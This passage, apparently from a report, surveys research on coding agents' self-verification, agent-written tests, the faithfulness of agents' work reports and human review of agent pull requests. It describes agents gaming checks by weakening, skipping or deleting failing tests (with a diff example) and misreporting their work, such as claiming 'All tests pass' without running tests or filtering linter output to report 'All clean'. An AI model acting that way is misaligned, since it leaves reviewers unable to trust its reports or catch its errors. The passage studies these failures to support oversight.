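The return form could easily get a confirmatory test too. Suppose the agent tests ten orders that all arrive on the day the customer places them. The order and delivery dates are then the same, so a program that counts from the wrong date still gives the right answer. The ten passing tests would provide no evidence about whether the agent chose the right date.

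### How much a pass is worth

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' checks of their own work are right. The researchers ran ten models three times each on 89 benchmark tasks, such as completing a mathematical proof, that an agent carries out by typing commands. Other language models read the record of each run, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether its next checks showed an error. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the agent's checks had been right.

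| Measure | Definition | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Of all first complete solutions, the share that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Error detection rate | Of the wrong solutions, the share where the check showed an error | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Of the checks that showed an error, the share where the solution was wrong | 92.65% |
| Correct pass rate | Of the correct solutions, the share that passed the check | 90.25% |
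| Verification pass reliability | Of the solutions that passed, the share that were correct | 51.52% |
| Repair success rate | Of the errors detected, the share where the agent's final solution was correct | 49.36% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and when a check showed an error, there was nearly always one. But they missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

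Misread requirements probably account for only some of these misses. Luo and colleagues counted any look at the result as a check, even listing a folder to see if a file existed, so some passes came from very shallow checks. The labels are also imperfect, since the three models that did the labeling were right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

The 51.52% depends heavily on how many solutions were correct before the check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows by how much. If *p* is the share of first solutions that are correct, then:

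```
                              0.9025 × p
P(correct, given a pass) = ------------------------------
                            0.9025 × p + 0.386 × (1 − p)
```

The 0.386 is the share of wrong solutions that pass, which is 1 − 0.6143. (The true share is slightly lower, because a few checks gave no usable result.) For 100 solutions, the formula works out as follows:

| Correct before the check | Correct and pass | Wrong and pass | Share of passes that are correct |
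|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |

In the first row, 27 of the 30 correct solutions pass, but so do 27 of the 70 wrong ones. The ten models were close to this case, with 31.9% of their first solutions correct on average. In the last row, the checks are no better, but there are only 20 wrong solutions to catch.

The same averages show that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3 (0.9025 / 0.386). A failure multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by about 6.3, because checks flag 61% of wrong solutions and at most 10% of correct ones.

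This is why the same check is worth more from a stronger agent. Four of the ten models illustrate it:

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. Solutions that GPT-5.5 passed were still more than twice as likely to be correct as those Qwen3.5-9B passed, because GPT-5.5 had made fewer errors before the check. Of all GPT-5.5's solutions, 49% were correct, and the rate was only 15 percentage points higher among those that passed. A reviewer's confidence in a passed solution should therefore come mostly from how often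 the model is correct before any check.

The difficulty of the task matters in the same way. If an agent gets nearly all one-line fixes right, passing tests on another one are reassuring. The same agent may get most changes to a payment system wrong at first, so passing tests there should reassure the reviewer much less. Newer models solve more tasks at the first attempt, so their passing tests are probably stronger evidence than the averages suggest, unless they have also become worse at catching their own errors.

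### What testing does for the agent

A check that gives the reviewer weak evidence can still help the agent. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the share of correct solutions rose on average from 31.9% when the agents first had a complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run. Individual models gained between 14.6 and 36.5 percentage points. The reviewer sees the final version, so she benefits from these repairs even if she never looks at the tests.

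In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n. Its first proof looked finished, but the proof checker rejected one step, and the agent corrected it. The agent hadn't written the checker, so a mistake in its reasoning couldn't make the checker accept a faulty proof.

Self-testing may not account for the whole 25.4-point gain. That figure includes the effect of everything the agents did after their first complete attempt, and the study had no comparison group of agents that couldn't check their work.

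Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, came closer to such a comparison. They analyzed 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix 500 real issues from Python projects. The models' habits differed enormously. Kimi K2 Thinking created new test files in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4% of the issues, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. The researchers then told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

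| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in text the model had to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the tests were useless, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. Both models that stopped writing test files solved slightly fewer issues, and the results for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. All the agents could still run the projects' existing tests. But new test files seem to have contributed much less to solving these issues than you would expect from their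 number.

One reason may be that agents often use these files to look at the program rather than to test it. For a solved issue, Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about 20 statements that printed a value and only 5 assertions, on average. The difference looks like this:

```
print(delivery_fee(50))          shows the fee, whatever it is
assert delivery_fee(50) == 0     fails if the fee is not 0
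```

Printing values is a sensible way for an agent to find out what the code does, but a file that only prints values will run without an error as long as the program doesn't crash. If the agent reports that the file passed, the reviewer learns almost nothing about whether the values were right.

### Agents' tests compared with people's

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of 24,941 test files from people's pull requests with that of a random sample of the same size from agents' pull requests, without running any of them. Agents more often tried awkward inputs. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of agents' files and 11.2% of people's, and an empty list or similar collection appeared in 14.9% of agents' files and 8.1% of people's. Agents' files also more often used random values, which can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next.

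The study also rated how strict the assertions were and found that people's were slightly stricter. But its tool couldn't read the plain `assert` style that many Python projects use, and Jhanglani and colleagues say this invalidates a direct comparison. The agents' lead in testing awkward inputs doesn't show that their tests find more faults either, because an agent can test a basket worth 0 euros and still expect the wrong delivery fee.

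*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for generated tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs in open-source Python projects. A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. The model's tests caught 20 of the 29 (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5 (17.2%).

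The model had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the repair and a description of the bug, while the people had written their tests without knowing about the bug. Vathana and colleagues are clear that this isn't a fair comparison of skill. The task is also quite different from an agent testing a feature it has just built. The study does show that even an older model can write a precise test when it knows what the program should do.

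That fits the results of Konstantinou and colleagues, whose models worked from faulty code and detected few of its faults. In both studies, the model's ability to write a test seems to have mattered less than the information it had about the correct result. Generated tests should therefore be most useful for bugs that somebody has already diagnosed. In the delivery complaint, for example, once the developer has checked the shop's terms, she can tell the agent that an order of exactly 50 euros must ship free. The agent then only has to turn this into a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

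### Tests that an agent weakens to get a pass

An agent that misreads the return policy writes a test that honestly reflects its understanding. An agent can also get a pass by changing a test that fails. Suppose a colleague's test requires free delivery at exactly 50 euros, and the agent's code charges 4 euros. The agent edits the test instead of the code:

```
-    assert delivery_fee(50) == 0
+    assert delivery_fee(50) >= 0
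```

The new line accepts any fee that isn't negative, so the test now passes. The agent could get the same result by deleting the test, or by making the program return 0 for the one amount the test uses.

The agent could also mark the test as skipped, which a reviewer may easily overlook. Yin and colleagues examined the benchmarks they had planned to use and dropped 35 tasks because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. A team whose CI made the same mistake would see every test reported as passed even if the agent had skipped the only one that mattered.

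Unlike an honest misreading, a weakened test leaves traces. The diff contains the edited assertion, and the trajectory contains a failed run followed by an edit to the test. If the project keeps its tests in one folder, a reviewer can list everything the branch has changed there:

```
git diff main...HEAD -- tests/
```

An agent can have a legitimate reason to edit a test. If the shop raises its minimum order for free delivery to 60 euros, the old test has to change. The reviewer can only tell such an edit from cheating by comparing the new test with the request.

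The error rates from these studies don't measure how often agents weaken tests. Dhuri's 11 steps are consistent with an honest misreading, since Codex CLI had stated the extra requirement in its messages. Luo and colleagues recorded each agent's first checks, before it changed anything in response. A run would count as a detected error without a successful repair whether the agent loosened the check after seeing the error or tried to fix the code and failed, and the published rates don't separate the two.

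The empty stand-ins in Sumner's port of Bun were a similar shortcut around a different check, the compiler, but the agents' long comments revealed them. The mistake in the return form would leave no such clue. The command above would list one new test and no removals, and the trajectory might contain no failures. The reviewer would have to notice that the test requires a return on 16 March to be refused, only ten days after the item arrived.

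## How far an agent's account of its work matches the record

The agent that misread the return policy could truthfully report that it had built the form and that its test passed. Other reports are wrong about the work itself, as when an agent says it ran a test that it never ran, or that a fix is live when customers still have the old version. A developer who followed every step would notice the error, but one who returns to three finished tasks may have only the reports and the diffs.

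The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed its summary of the changes or relied on passing tests. They mostly delegated small tasks, and longer tasks have more steps that nobody sees. An agent that continues the work in a new session may also start from the earlier agent's report, so a mistake in that report can carry over into the new work.

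### Four claims about 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions. They used 5,851 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection from developers who chose to have their sessions recorded. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median final message contained four claims. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of its session's actions.

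A short report is reasonable because nobody wants to read about all 59 actions. However, reviewers can't tell from a report's length whether there is a problem with the code. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than its actions. This is a problem because some of the interviewed developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. The comparison covered only the order of broad types of action, so it doesn't show that these reports were false. But some individual claims clearly had no support. One agent reported "All tests pass" when the only commands it had run were text searches in the test files.

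### What makes a claim unfaithful

The most detailed study of such claims is from November. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. They began with 1,221 examples of inaccurate reporting from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and kept those where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake. Two researchers compared each claim with the original request and the records, and sorted 339 claims into four categories:

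| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to expect all results, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others |
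| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims fit two categories. The researchers left another 56 claims unclassified because the records were incomplete.

Evidence counted only if it matched the claim in subject, conditions and version. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. In the online shop, an agent that changed `delivery_fee` without testing it could still accurately report the change. But if it tested the fee only for Belgium and reported that it worked for every country, the claim would go beyond its records and be unfaithful, even if the fee later turned out to be right everywhere.

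The word doesn't imply that the agent meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues compared statements with records, and neither shows why a model wrote a sentence. An agent that misunderstood a command's output would get the same label as one that understood it and reported something else.

### "Done" after 225 passing tests

In one case, a pull request from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository on GitHub) had merge conflicts. The agent combined the two versions of the code and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed the result and reported "Done."

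The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, but the pull request didn't change. It then found that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the contributor's fork. It pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained the right commit and could be merged.

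In the second case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the version customers use, was "deployed and healthy". The agent had a real health result, but it listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old program was still running and the new build hadn't started.

The evidence in both cases was genuine. The 225 tests had passed, and the production system was healthy. But the tests couldn't show where the agent had pushed the code, and the health check ran on a version without the fix. A reviewer could have caught either mistake by comparing commit IDs, without reading any code.

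An agent can also discard evidence that its report is wrong. One agent ran Biome, which checks code for errors and formatting, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". It saw that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages.

A correct overall verdict can come with a wrong account. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave models records of test runs to interpret. The models' 122 verdicts were all correct, but 16 responses misstated facts and 11 others claimed more than the evidence covered.

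### How many reports contain such a claim

Since the 339 claims all came from known disputes, they can't show how common the problem is. For that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim:

| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 273 | 62.76% |
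| One | 62 | 14.25% |
| Two | 43 | 9.89% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.10% |

The 37% figure doesn't measure how many of the agents' changes were wrong, because an agent can finish a task correctly and still describe part of it wrongly. A miscounted to-do list also counts as much as a false claim about production. The researchers may have missed some problems, since they counted only those they could establish from the records.

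The sample is also narrow. *SWE-chat* covers public repositories and early adopters, and Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions in the version Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. The rate could differ in company projects with stricter release procedures. It could also differ for newer models, since the sessions Tang and colleagues took from *SWE-chat* date from January to April 2026.

In 20,574 sessions from *SWE-chat* and a second source, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's behavior. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reporting by the agent. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became rarer overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Agents seem to have improved faster at the work than at describing it, though developers may also have become quicker to object to false reports.

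Reports that admit a problem seem more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which said the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

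### What a challenged claim costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputes from the first faulty report until the user and agent had dealt with the problem. This took a median of three further user turns and a median of 5.57 minutes. A few long disputes raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes. One dispute in ten took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the agent's responses and commands, but not the time the user spent reading, thinking or trying the program. They also include work that was necessary anyway. In the "Done" case, the agent would have had to push to the fork even if it had reported accurately from the start. The figures therefore don't measure how much time the false claim alone added.

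Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these disputes, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

Among the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, agents corrected themselves in only 2.99%, while 91.49% required the developer to push back. These percentages cover fewer than one in ten episodes, because the rest had no visible resolution. They also leave out false claims that nobody challenged, which may do the most harm.

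### Descriptions that don't match the diff

A reviewer can catch some false claims without reading the trajectory. If an agent claims in its pull request to have added tests for delivery to Monaco, but the diff contains no test file, the reviewer can see the problem from the list of changed files.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, searched for such mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each one on three rough comparisons:

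- whether the length of the description suited the size of the change
- whether the types of file it mentioned appeared in the diff
- whether its wording suited the type of task.

By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were a poor match for the code. The researchers read and classified 432 descriptions that matched their diffs only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. These percentages apply only to the mismatched descriptions, not to all the agents' pull requests.

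The 1.7% isn't comparable with the 37% from Yang and colleagues. The score flags obvious mismatches between the text and the files, and it detected only 54.8% of the clear mismatches in a human-labeled sample. It also can't be used to check claims about tests or deployment. In the "Done" case, the description of the merge could have matched the diff perfectly.

Project maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with badly matching descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 and had only 3.4% of those merged. Many of Copilot's may have been unfinished, since the paper advises reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the merge rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% and 82%. Maintainers may have merged most of the other agents' badly described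 changes because the code was fine.

In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, a small case study of their own system, Lei and Lei (2026) looked for ten fixes that an agent had reported as passed. Four failed the check where the agent said they were. Two of those were in a different file, one was in a folder the search didn't cover, and they couldn't reproduce their own verdict on the fourth.

### Using a model to check the report

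Checking every claim by hand takes more time than reviewers have, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the trajectory up to that point and guidance based on the four categories. The model lists the claims it can check, compares each with the records and quotes its evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

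They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | Faithful claims flagged, out of 1,872 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Simple question | 289 | 78 | 59.71% | 78.75% |

About one claim in five was unfaithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, only about one in 30 was unfaithful, so a reviewer could reasonably start with the flagged ones. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead, which the simple question had missed.

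Its false alarms tend to come from too strict a standard of proof. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

These results may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's performance. The same team defined the categories, labeled the claims and built the detector, so all three could share oversights. The detector also needs the trajectory, and a reviewer who receives only a pull request may not have it.

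Earlier models were much worse at checking an agent's claims against the record, and they tended to accept the claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare claims with session logs, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a person had judged unsupported.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well five models could judge whether customer-service agents had really completed tasks such as refunds. Given one real success and one false claim of success, the best set-up could tell which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges rated a task as more likely complete when the agent's closing message contained confident wording such as "successfully", whether or not the task was complete. The models were older and the tasks weren't coding, but agents can use the same wording in pull request descriptions.

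### When a better description looks like better testing

Dautovi and Wu (2026) encountered this problem in *VeeReview* while studying whether each change in agents' pull requests came with the right kind of check. They used the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a type of test. For example, a change to a single function calls for a unit test, and a change to the connection between two programs calls for an integration test.

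The study compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The two pull requests in each pair came from the same repository, were no more than 90 days apart and were as similar in size as possible. A language model judged three of the V-Model's four levels, and a fixed rule decided the fourth by checking for test files, without using the pull request's description.

Before the main analysis, Dautovi and Wu had registered a prediction that agents would leave out the matching check more often than people. The result was the opposite at every level:

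| Work and its matching check | Decided by | Check missing, agents | Check missing, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance evidence | Model | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System design and system test | Model | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Architecture and integration test | Model | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Module design and unit test | Rule | 42.3% | 48.4% |

The difference for integration tests wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but the other three were.

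The instrument behind this favorable result for agents failed its validation test. Dautovi and Wu had required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time at every level, but on 25 pull requests agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two people who supplied the labels also barely agreed with each other, so their labels can't show how wrong the instrument was. When the model judged the same pull requests again, a quarter of the comparisons between runs gave a different result.

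The fixed rule gives a clue to what the model was responding to. Agents' changes had a matching check more often than people's, by an average of 17.0 percentage points at the three levels the model judged but only 6.1 under the rule. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to link to the issue they addressed (29.7% against 11.6%) and to include tests. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, agents still led by 6.8 to 10.8 points at the levels the model judged, but their lead under the rule disappeared (−1.2 points, 95% interval −3.9 to +2.4).

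Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's verdicts partly reflected how authors presented their changes, which seems likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The rule covers a different kind of check from the other three levels, and adjusting for included tests removes part of what the rule measures. Without that adjustment, agents led by 3.1 points under the rule, which is still compatible with no difference. The rule is also crude, because a test file with a matching name may not test the changed code.

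A human reviewer can make the same mistake as the model and treat a thorough description as evidence that the code is right. Suppose two pull requests add the shop's foreign delivery fee with identical diffs. One description reads "Adds fee for foreign orders." The other links to the original request and has a section headed "Verification" with three completed checks. The second is more useful because it gives the reviewer something to look up, but until she does, she has no more evidence that the fee is right. An agent may routinely add such a section, even for a change it never ran.

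## How people review agent-written pull requests

A "Verification" section helps only if someone reads it. GitHub's public records show how often people comment on agents' changes, what they write and what they merge, but not how carefully they read the code. Most published counts also come from open-source projects and agents used in 2025.

### Two samples that seem to disagree

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review. But in repositories where the data also included pull requests by people, those by agents had a recorded review slightly more often (71.08% against 65.48%).

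These repositories are part of the larger sample, so subtracting them shows where the unreviewed changes are:

| Repositories | Agents' pull requests | No recorded review |
|---|---|---|
| Also had people's pull requests in the data | 9,616 | 2,781 (28.9%) |
| All others | 23,980 | 17,840 (74.4%) |
| Total | 33,596 | 20,621 (61.4%) |

The 61% figure therefore mostly describes projects where hardly anyone leaves a review on an agent's change, and it doesn't compare those changes with people's changes there. The 71% figure is a better guide to whether agents' changes get less attention, because it compares both kinds of change in the same repositories, but Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

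The agents' small lead in those repositories comes entirely from reviews by AI tools:

| Who left a review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But they seldom reviewed an agent's pull request without an AI tool also commenting. Among pull requests that had any review, 8.08% of agents' and 25.21% of people's had comments only from people.

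### Comments that instruct the agent

Human comments on agents' pull requests were also more likely to tell an agent to do something (25.92%, compared with 1.63% on people's pull requests). Duma and colleagues identified these comments by searching for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "rebase". This method classified 96.5% of 800 hand-checked comments correctly.

An instruction may or may not follow from a careful reading. Both of these comments would count as instructions:

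```
@agent fix the failing check
@agent the return period starts at delivery, not at the order.
       Fix the code and the test.
```

A developer can write the first after glancing at the CI results, but she must read the test and know the shop's terms to write the second.

The number of comments is a poor measure of oversight because some comments instruct agents or start automated jobs. In Duma and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests average 0.66 human comments each, 17% lower than the 0.79 for people's. Without the instructions and job triggers, the averages are 0.43 and 0.74, and the agents' figure is 42% lower. Neither comparison is clearly right, since some instructions contain real criticism and the remaining comments include "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

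Duma and colleagues had to count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read it, ran it herself and merged it without writing anything. But a change with eight comments from an AI tool and one "@agent fix these" would look well reviewed, even if no person had understood the code.

### What changed by early 2026

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* has the newest figures on how many agent-written pull requests people review. They come from a separate analysis of data up to February 2026 from 2,860 open-source repositories with pull requests by both agents and people. In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the roughly 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

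So the picture of projects merging most agents' work unseen is out of date, at least for projects like these. But the review often came from the person who had started the agent:

| People in the review discussion, average per project | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
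| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than 12% because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.)

Whether agents' changes are independently reviewed more often than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it can count as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had one, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, the figure for agents' changes falls to 25.4%.

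The second way of counting seems more useful for catching a misread requirement. A developer who knows the shop's terms can notice when an agent gets them wrong. But if she told the agent to count 14 days from the order, she will probably approve code that does so. She is also the only person who learns how the new code works.

Projects also reviewed some kinds of change much less often than others. Among projects that merged pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganize code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. A test with a wrong expected result can make later changes look correct when they aren't, though tests may seem the safest changes to leave unreviewed because they don't run in the finished product.

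### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved agents' changes more often and commented on them less as they reviewed more of them. It followed 400 people who each did at least 10 such reviews over about seven months of 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories declined over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient toward everyone.

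Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation: reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents had improved. As evidence, they point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also give a careful reviewer less to comment on, so this pattern fits both explanations.

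This trend and the one in *3100 Opinions* could both be true, although the paper presents them as opposites. One analysis measured whether merged changes had any human review, and the other measured what regular reviewers did during reviews. Projects may now review more of their agents' changes while each reviewer comments less.

### What "11.8% more rounds" means

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people go through 11.8% more review rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The original study, though, counted something smaller than review rounds on whole pull requests.

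The 11.8% figure comes from a 2026 paper by Zhong, Noei and colleagues. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counted the comments in conversations attached to one block of changed code, including the agent's own replies. It compared 6,519 conversations that people had started about agents' code with 116,874 about people's code, all from before December 2025. Conversations about people's code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agents' code averaged about 1.97, or about one extra comment for every five conversations. These counts don't measure how much time reviewers spent.

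Some of the extra comments waste time. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. The reviewer eventually complained that it should have said so before offering.

Zhong and colleagues also found that people asked agents fewer questions. In conversations started by a person, 31% of first comments on another person's code were attempts to understand the change, compared with 17% on agents' code. Suggestions without a question or criticism made up 11.7% of comments on people's code and 32.6% on agents' code. This fits the instructions that Duma and colleagues counted. Reviewers may not expect a useful answer from an agent about why it wrote something, or they may find it quicker to have the agent change the code.

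Reviewers also contribute knowledge that isn't in the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on pull requests that agents opened up to September 2026. At least 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent's documentation recommended a function, and the reviewer pointed out that most users would want a different version from another file. People's pull requests also drew such comments, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups.

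### Why projects reject agents' changes

A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by agents and sorted them by what the record showed:

| Reason for the rejection | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 35.7% | Failing tests, or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work |
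| Workflow | 31.2% | A duplicate, a newer version of the same change, or no activity |
| No visible reason | 33.1% | Somebody closed it without a comment |

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), only 4.4% of rejections had a technical reason, such as a poor design or a new bug, whereas Peralta and colleagues attributed 36% of the rejections they read to technical failures. The two studies used different categories, and Peralta and colleagues counted failing checks as technical failures. Excluding silent closures would raise their figure to 53%.

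Reviewers also often abandon pull requests. Farrag reports that Ehsani and colleagues found that most rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicate pull requests, and failing builds or tests. An abandoned pull request may contain correct code that nobody took the time to check.

A merge also doesn't prove that the change was good as submitted. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added corrections. These corrections often concerned missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions rather than the main function of the code, so even working code can leave a maintainer with work to do before merging. In 79.1% there was no sign of either kind of correction, which could mean that the code was fine or that nobody reviewed it closely.

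Merge rates also vary too much between agents to measure quality. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that popular Python projects had merged 90% of the closed pull requests by OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of Devin's. Some of the gap may reflect how the projects work. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, Devin's pull requests were rejected more often for workflow reasons than for technical ones.

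Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also checked how often merged changes had introduced bugs, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often. This is mildly reassuring, but developers mostly gave these agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the data end in November 2025.

### Who pays, and which changes get a turn

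Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and the same share said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common. One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The answers about workload are impressions, as the survey didn't measure hours.

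Many respondents protect their time by sorting changes before they read them properly. Two-thirds (66.5%) wait until an AI-written change has passed CI or its tests, and 56.9% want a clear description of its purpose. Only 19.2% apply the same conditions to everybody's changes. The most common reasons to put off or skip a review were:

- a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%)
- a very large change that the author hasn't divided into parts (51.0%)
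- missing tests for new behavior (51.0%)
- unfamiliar code without any context or explanation (46.4%).

When a newcomer seems to have submitted an agent's output and moved on, the most popular response was to ask for a sign that they understand the change before reviewing it (55.6%). Respondents trusted a good reply to their first comments far more than an active GitHub profile. This is sensible because a newcomer's GitHub history is weak evidence that they understand this particular change, although an agent can write the reply too.

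Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

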